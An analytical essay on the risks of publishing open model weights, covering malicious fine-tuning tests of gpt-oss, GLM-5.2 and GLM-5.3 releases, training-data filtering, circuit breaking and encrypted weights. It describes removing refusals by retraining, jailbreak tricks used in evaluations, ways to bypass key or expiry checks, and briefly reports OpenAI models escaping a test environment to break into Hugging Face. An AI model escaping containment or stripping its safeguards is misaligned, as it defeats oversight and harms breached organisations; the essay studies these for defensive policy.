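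OpenAI's threshold for concern was "High" capability. In biology, this means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had judged o3 below this level, so the researchers used it as their main comparison.

The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four main biology tests and lower on the other three. It was worse than human experts at debugging laboratory protocols. On outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web access. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. The researchers concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public.

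The hacking training achieved very little. Scores on the professional challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, where it had to carry out a whole attack, every model scored zero without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but an attacker on a live system would risk discovery.

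This was a serious test, and much more informative than counting refusals, but it had several weaknesses. The researchers had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software to train on, and they used fairly simple tools. They also didn't give rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they underestimated what people could already do with those models. This error is on the cautious side, because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

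The hacking result was also likely to go out of date. Wallace and colleagues found that the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as poor time management, trouble using its tools or abandoning promising ideas. Developers were working hard on those problems anyway. Less than a year later, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The two networks aren't directly comparable, but a developer in 2026 could not have relied on OpenAI's result from 2025.

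### The outside review of gpt-oss

OpenAI had the research organization METR review its method. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI said it had adopted nine, but METR's table lists eight as adopted, and METR describes one more as partially addressed.

METR could recommend only things that OpenAI could do within 14 business days, and it did not judge whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, though OpenAI had it remove a comparison with an unpublished draft.

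METR urgently recommended publishing clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them. Outsiders therefore know how the altered model scored but can't tell what score would have stopped the release. OpenAI may have a good reason to keep some details of dangerous biology tests private, but it hardly needs to keep the thresholds secret to do that.

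METR also mentions a case that the tests left out. A biotechnology company might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own research and publish the result, which a much less capable person could then misuse. Tse and colleagues likewise warn developers against considering each group of users separately. An ordinary user who can't retrain a model can download one that a professional team has already altered.

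Zhang suggests writing down the imagined attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time before the tests begin. This would make results easier to compare. If one developer tests against a lone amateur with a week and another against a funded team with a year, both might report that their model is safe but mean quite different things.

Comparing a new model with existing ones can also mislead. If each of ten successive releases raised the risk by 5%, every developer could say that its model made little difference, but together they would raise it by 63%. Wallace and colleagues accept this point and recommend considering absolute risk as well.

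### Staged release and GLM-5.3

In its 2024 letter to the US government, Microsoft recommended releasing some risky models in stages. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3, which it announced on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled environments.

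Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but it wrote on the model's Hugging Face card that the model's hacking ability developed "faster than we expected". In the company's tests, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. GLM-5.2 had scored 24.4%, and the best closed models scored over 76%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. A US government laboratory measured GLM-5.2 at 21.4%, close enough to suggest that Z.ai's figures are reliable.

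Access widened quickly. By 18 August, noze was describing how to use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's programming interface. On 25 August, 11 days after the announcement and three days before the deadline, Z.ai published the weights. noze found that one set of compressed copies alone had 74,544 downloads by 2 September.

Until 25 August, Z.ai could have stopped the release at any time, and it was the only party that clearly could. The security partners could report problems, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they had a veto. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned on 17 August that open models with such skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", but he had no say over the release and works for a competitor. The US government could not order a Chinese company to keep its weights private.

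It is less clear what would have made Z.ai stop. When the company announced the tests, it also announced when it would publish the weights. None of the accounts of the release describes a test result that would have led Z.ai to cancel it, and noze's description of what came with the weights covers the license and benchmark methods but no findings from the partners. Z.ai may have had strict internal criteria, but publishing them would have been more reassuring. For example, it could have promised to wait another month if partners could use the model to break into more than a certain number of fully updated systems.

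The strongest argument for the delay was that it gave defenders time to use the model first. Z.ai's public register listed 2,436 flaws that its models had helped find, including more than a thousand rated high or critical. But on 18 August, a week before the weights came out, Z.ai had disclosed only 53. The rest were still under embargo, with their details kept secret while the software's maintainers worked on them. Many may have had fixes in progress, but security researchers commonly give maintainers about 90 days to fix a flaw, and people then need time to install the fix. An 11-day delay could help with only a small part of that work.

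It was still a useful precedent. Z.ai warned of the danger before the release, gave defenders a short head start and kept the option of canceling. It also appears to have tested the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash publicly before releasing its weights, by offering it on OpenRouter and other services under the name Ox Alpha.

### GLM-5.2 and testing after release

Two months earlier, on 16 June, Z.ai had published GLM-5.2 without reporting any results for hacking ability or safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, although the published version includes a stock market figure from 17 July.

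CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out, both overall and at hacking. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used well-known tricks for getting around refusals. But when they gave it ten ExploitBench tasks that stated no criminal purpose, it never refused to develop an attack. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

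These findings were useful to companies deciding whether to adopt GLM-5.2, but they came too late to affect its release. If CAISI had found something alarming, Z.ai could have changed only its next model. The agency also tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals intact. As CAISI says, this measures only how easily people can misuse the model by asking, and someone who removes the refusals could do more.

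Open weights did make the assessment easier. CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't need Z.ai's permission and the company couldn't watch the tests. Giving government testers the weights before publication would keep most of this advantage, but the developer would have to trust the testers not to leak them. That may be difficult when the company is Chinese and the testers work for the US government. AISI or a Chinese institute could test the model instead.

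### What Z.ai now recommends

Three of the eight contributors to Tse and colleagues' framework work for Z.ai, so the company helped write the advice on when to publish models like its own. The recommendations are still fairly demanding:

| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| **Before training** | Filter hazardous material from the training data, and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards |
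| **During development** | Use safeguards that are harder to remove, and provide filters that prevent accidental misuse |
| **Before release** | Alter the weights to find the worst case, give auditors full access, and compare the model with tools already available |
| **At release** | Consider hosted, restricted or staged access before full publication, and publish detailed documentation |
| **After release** | Look for misuse of public derivatives and similar hosted models, and share warnings |

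The developer then places the model in a green, yellow or red zone. It may publish the weights of a green model, whose risks are broadly acceptable even after someone removes the safeguards or trains it to do harm. It should restrict or stage access to a yellow model and suspend the release of a red one. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that if a model turns out to be red after publication, only other people's defenses can help.

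The framework gives examples of red lines but no score that separates the zones for an open-weight release. Its advice to developers is to weigh how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could do with it and how well society could cope. A conscientious company could use this advice well, but a company in a hurry could justify almost any decision because it chooses the zone for its own model.

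Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release and say, based on Z.ai's own statement on X, that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say which zone the model was in. If it was yellow in mid-August, it should have become green by the 25th, because publishing the weights removed the restrictions that had made the risk tolerable. That change would have needed a reason beyond the passage of 11 days, such as better defenses or reassuring test results.

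### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to make the weights safer, so that every copy has some protection. The most promising method is to keep dangerous information out of the training data. Even someone who removes the model's refusals can't recover facts it was never trained on.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several language models from scratch to know as little as possible about topics related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For safety, the researchers measured the models' knowledge with questions that were related to such weapons but not dangerous in themselves.

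Their filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. About 92% of the main training documents were not flagged. In the stronger version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In the weaker version, they did the same for the main training data, but for the final stage of training a small language model examined the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

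On one version of the test, where a model rated each possible answer separately, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as an unfiltered model. The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them on 305 million tokens of the kind of biology text that had been removed, in up to 10,000 steps, each a small change to the weights. The models still substantially resisted the attack, whereas earlier defenses had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

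Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles also left the effect of the filtering intact, but it quickly undid a safeguard that the researchers had added after the initial training.

The results are encouraging, but an attacker could do much more than the researchers did. The researchers' attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly a hundred dollars to rent for that long. Anyone who can manage that could run the attack for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think finding suitable training text may be the bigger obstacle, since the biology dataset they used was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. A government or a well-funded group could presumably afford such a project.

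Filtering doesn't help if the user supplies the missing information. When the researchers gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it without difficulty. A model connected to a search engine could look up a great deal, though it would still have to find the information. A person who can find it may not need the model, but a model could make a difficult paper much easier to understand.

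It is also uncertain how well filtering works for large commercial models. OpenAI filtered hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology text had not been cut this way, and found no clear difference on biology tests. Casper and colleagues suggest that the details of the filtering matter a lot. Halving some datasets still leaves a model many chances to learn a fact, while the Deep Ignorance filter removed over 8% of all documents to miss as little as possible.

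For some abilities, there may be no suitable text to filter out. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for tendencies such as writing insults. Hacking skill is also hard to filter out, because a model that can repair insecure code has to understand how that code fails. GLM-5.3 gained its hacking skill by practicing after its main training, so filtering the original training text might not have prevented it.

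### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model to be harder for attackers to alter. In one method, circuit breaking, researchers record the patterns of numbers inside the model as it reads harmful text. They then train it to produce patterns at right angles to these, which scrambles its processing of the dangerous subject. At the same time, they train it to keep its usual patterns for harmless text. In another method, latent adversarial training, researchers disturb the model's internal numbers during training to provoke bad behavior, and train it to behave well anyway.

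Methods such as circuit breaking work well against someone who only types requests. In O'Brien and colleagues' tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering against such users, and unlike filtering it stopped models from using dangerous information the user supplied. It did much worse against someone who could retrain the weights, probably because the knowledge is still in the model and a little training is enough to make it usable again. Tse and colleagues cite an attack on similar methods that needed as few as ten examples, all unrelated to the hidden knowledge.

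Combining filtering with circuit breaking gave the best protection overall, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text. A developer should therefore treat these safeguards as making misuse slower and more expensive, and should run its worst-case tests with them removed. The safeguards may still deter many people, because retraining a model takes more effort than typing a request. But only one person has to retrain the model and upload the result, and people have already uploaded thousands of models with their refusals removed.

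### Encrypted and expiring weights

Tse and colleagues mention proposals to encrypt a model's parameters and have the graphics chip obtain a key before running it. After a withdrawal, the developer could refuse to issue new keys so that published copies stop working. Nobody has yet demonstrated this for a frontier model.

A computer needs the unencrypted weights to run a model, because it multiplies the incoming data by them at each layer. If the file is encrypted, the computer must decrypt it first. On an ordinary machine, the owner can then read the decrypted weights from memory and save them to a new file that needs no key. Revoking the key would affect only people who had followed the rules and not made such a copy.

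An expiry date cannot reliably disable published weights. The weights are only numbers, so a separate program has to check the date and block use after it. A user can change the computer's clock, delete the check or load the numbers into another program. Even if this took an expert a month, the expert could then publish a copy for everyone else to download.

A chip could keep the decrypted weights in protected memory that its owner can't read. This would be much harder to defeat, though people sometimes find flaws in secure hardware. It would also remove much of the point of publishing the weights, because researchers couldn't examine them, users couldn't freely retrain the model, and the model would run only on approved chips for as long as someone issued keys. The result would in effect be a hosted model running on the customer's premises. That could be a good product for a hospital that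 wants to keep its data in the building, but calling it an open-weight model would be misleading.

A more practical option may be to leave a dangerous ability out of the published file. Tse and colleagues describe attempts to confine selected abilities to separate parts of a model during training. The developer could then keep those parts on its own servers and publish the rest. So far, researchers have shown this only on a small scale. If it works for larger models, the developer won't need to revoke the dangerous part because it will never have published it.

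### Is it good that nobody can take the weights back?

Many users choose open weights partly because nobody can take the model away. AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that "providers can’t change or deprecate". A company that has spent months testing a model for its own purposes can keep using exactly that model. Anthropic's customers had no such protection in June 2026, when the US government's order ended their access to Fable 5 in a single evening.

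Scientists benefit too. If a provider changes or retires a hosted model, other researchers can't repeat an experiment that used it. With saved weights, they can run the same test on the same model ten years later, and study its internal workings, which most hosted services don't allow. (They still can't repeat the original training unless the developer also publishes the data and code.)

Hugging Face provides the best recent example of the benefit to defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate after the guardrails on leading American models blocked its requests. Investigating a break-in involves reading malicious code and reconstructing attacks, which can look very much like planning an attack. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 without having to persuade another company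 that its intentions were good.

The case is persuasive but not conclusive. Hugging Face makes money from open models and has an interest in showing their value. American developers could also fix the immediate problem by giving verified defenders less restricted versions of their models, and OpenAI and Anthropic already require organizations to register for their most capable hacking models. But a defender may not have registered before an attack, and approval could take too long in an emergency. Even approved users can lose access, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos 5.

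Attackers, like defenders, can keep using a published model indefinitely. AISI warns that publishing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If a criminal group builds its methods around an open model, no company can close its account, and any safeguard that fails on the first day will still fail years later. Zhang adds that an attacker needs only one successful attack, while a defender has to protect everything. But many defenders can use a model to repair a flaw permanently. Whether a release does more for defenders or attackers probably depends on how quickly people install the repairs.

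The danger is also easy to exaggerate. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the US and UK institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it failed to take full control of the target program in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with safeguards off, did so in about 20. However, GLM-5.3 scored well above Kimi K3 on this benchmark in Z.ai's tests, so Kimi K3's result is only mildly reassuring about later open models.

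Most of the benefits of published weights don't require a developer to publish its newest model immediately. A company that wants stability needs a good model that will keep working, and a scientist who wants to repeat an experiment needs the weights used originally. Hugging Face's investigators managed with a model less capable than the leading American ones. For a model with a new and dangerous ability, a developer could offer hosted access for several months, let defenders use it, and publish the weights once the most important repairs were in place. A small translation model wouldn't need this delay.

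If a developer delays publishing a model, a competitor may publish a similar one first. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 private, another company might have published something similar by early 2027. That weakens the case for withholding a model permanently, but the people repairing those 2,383 flaws would still have found a few months far more useful than 11 days.
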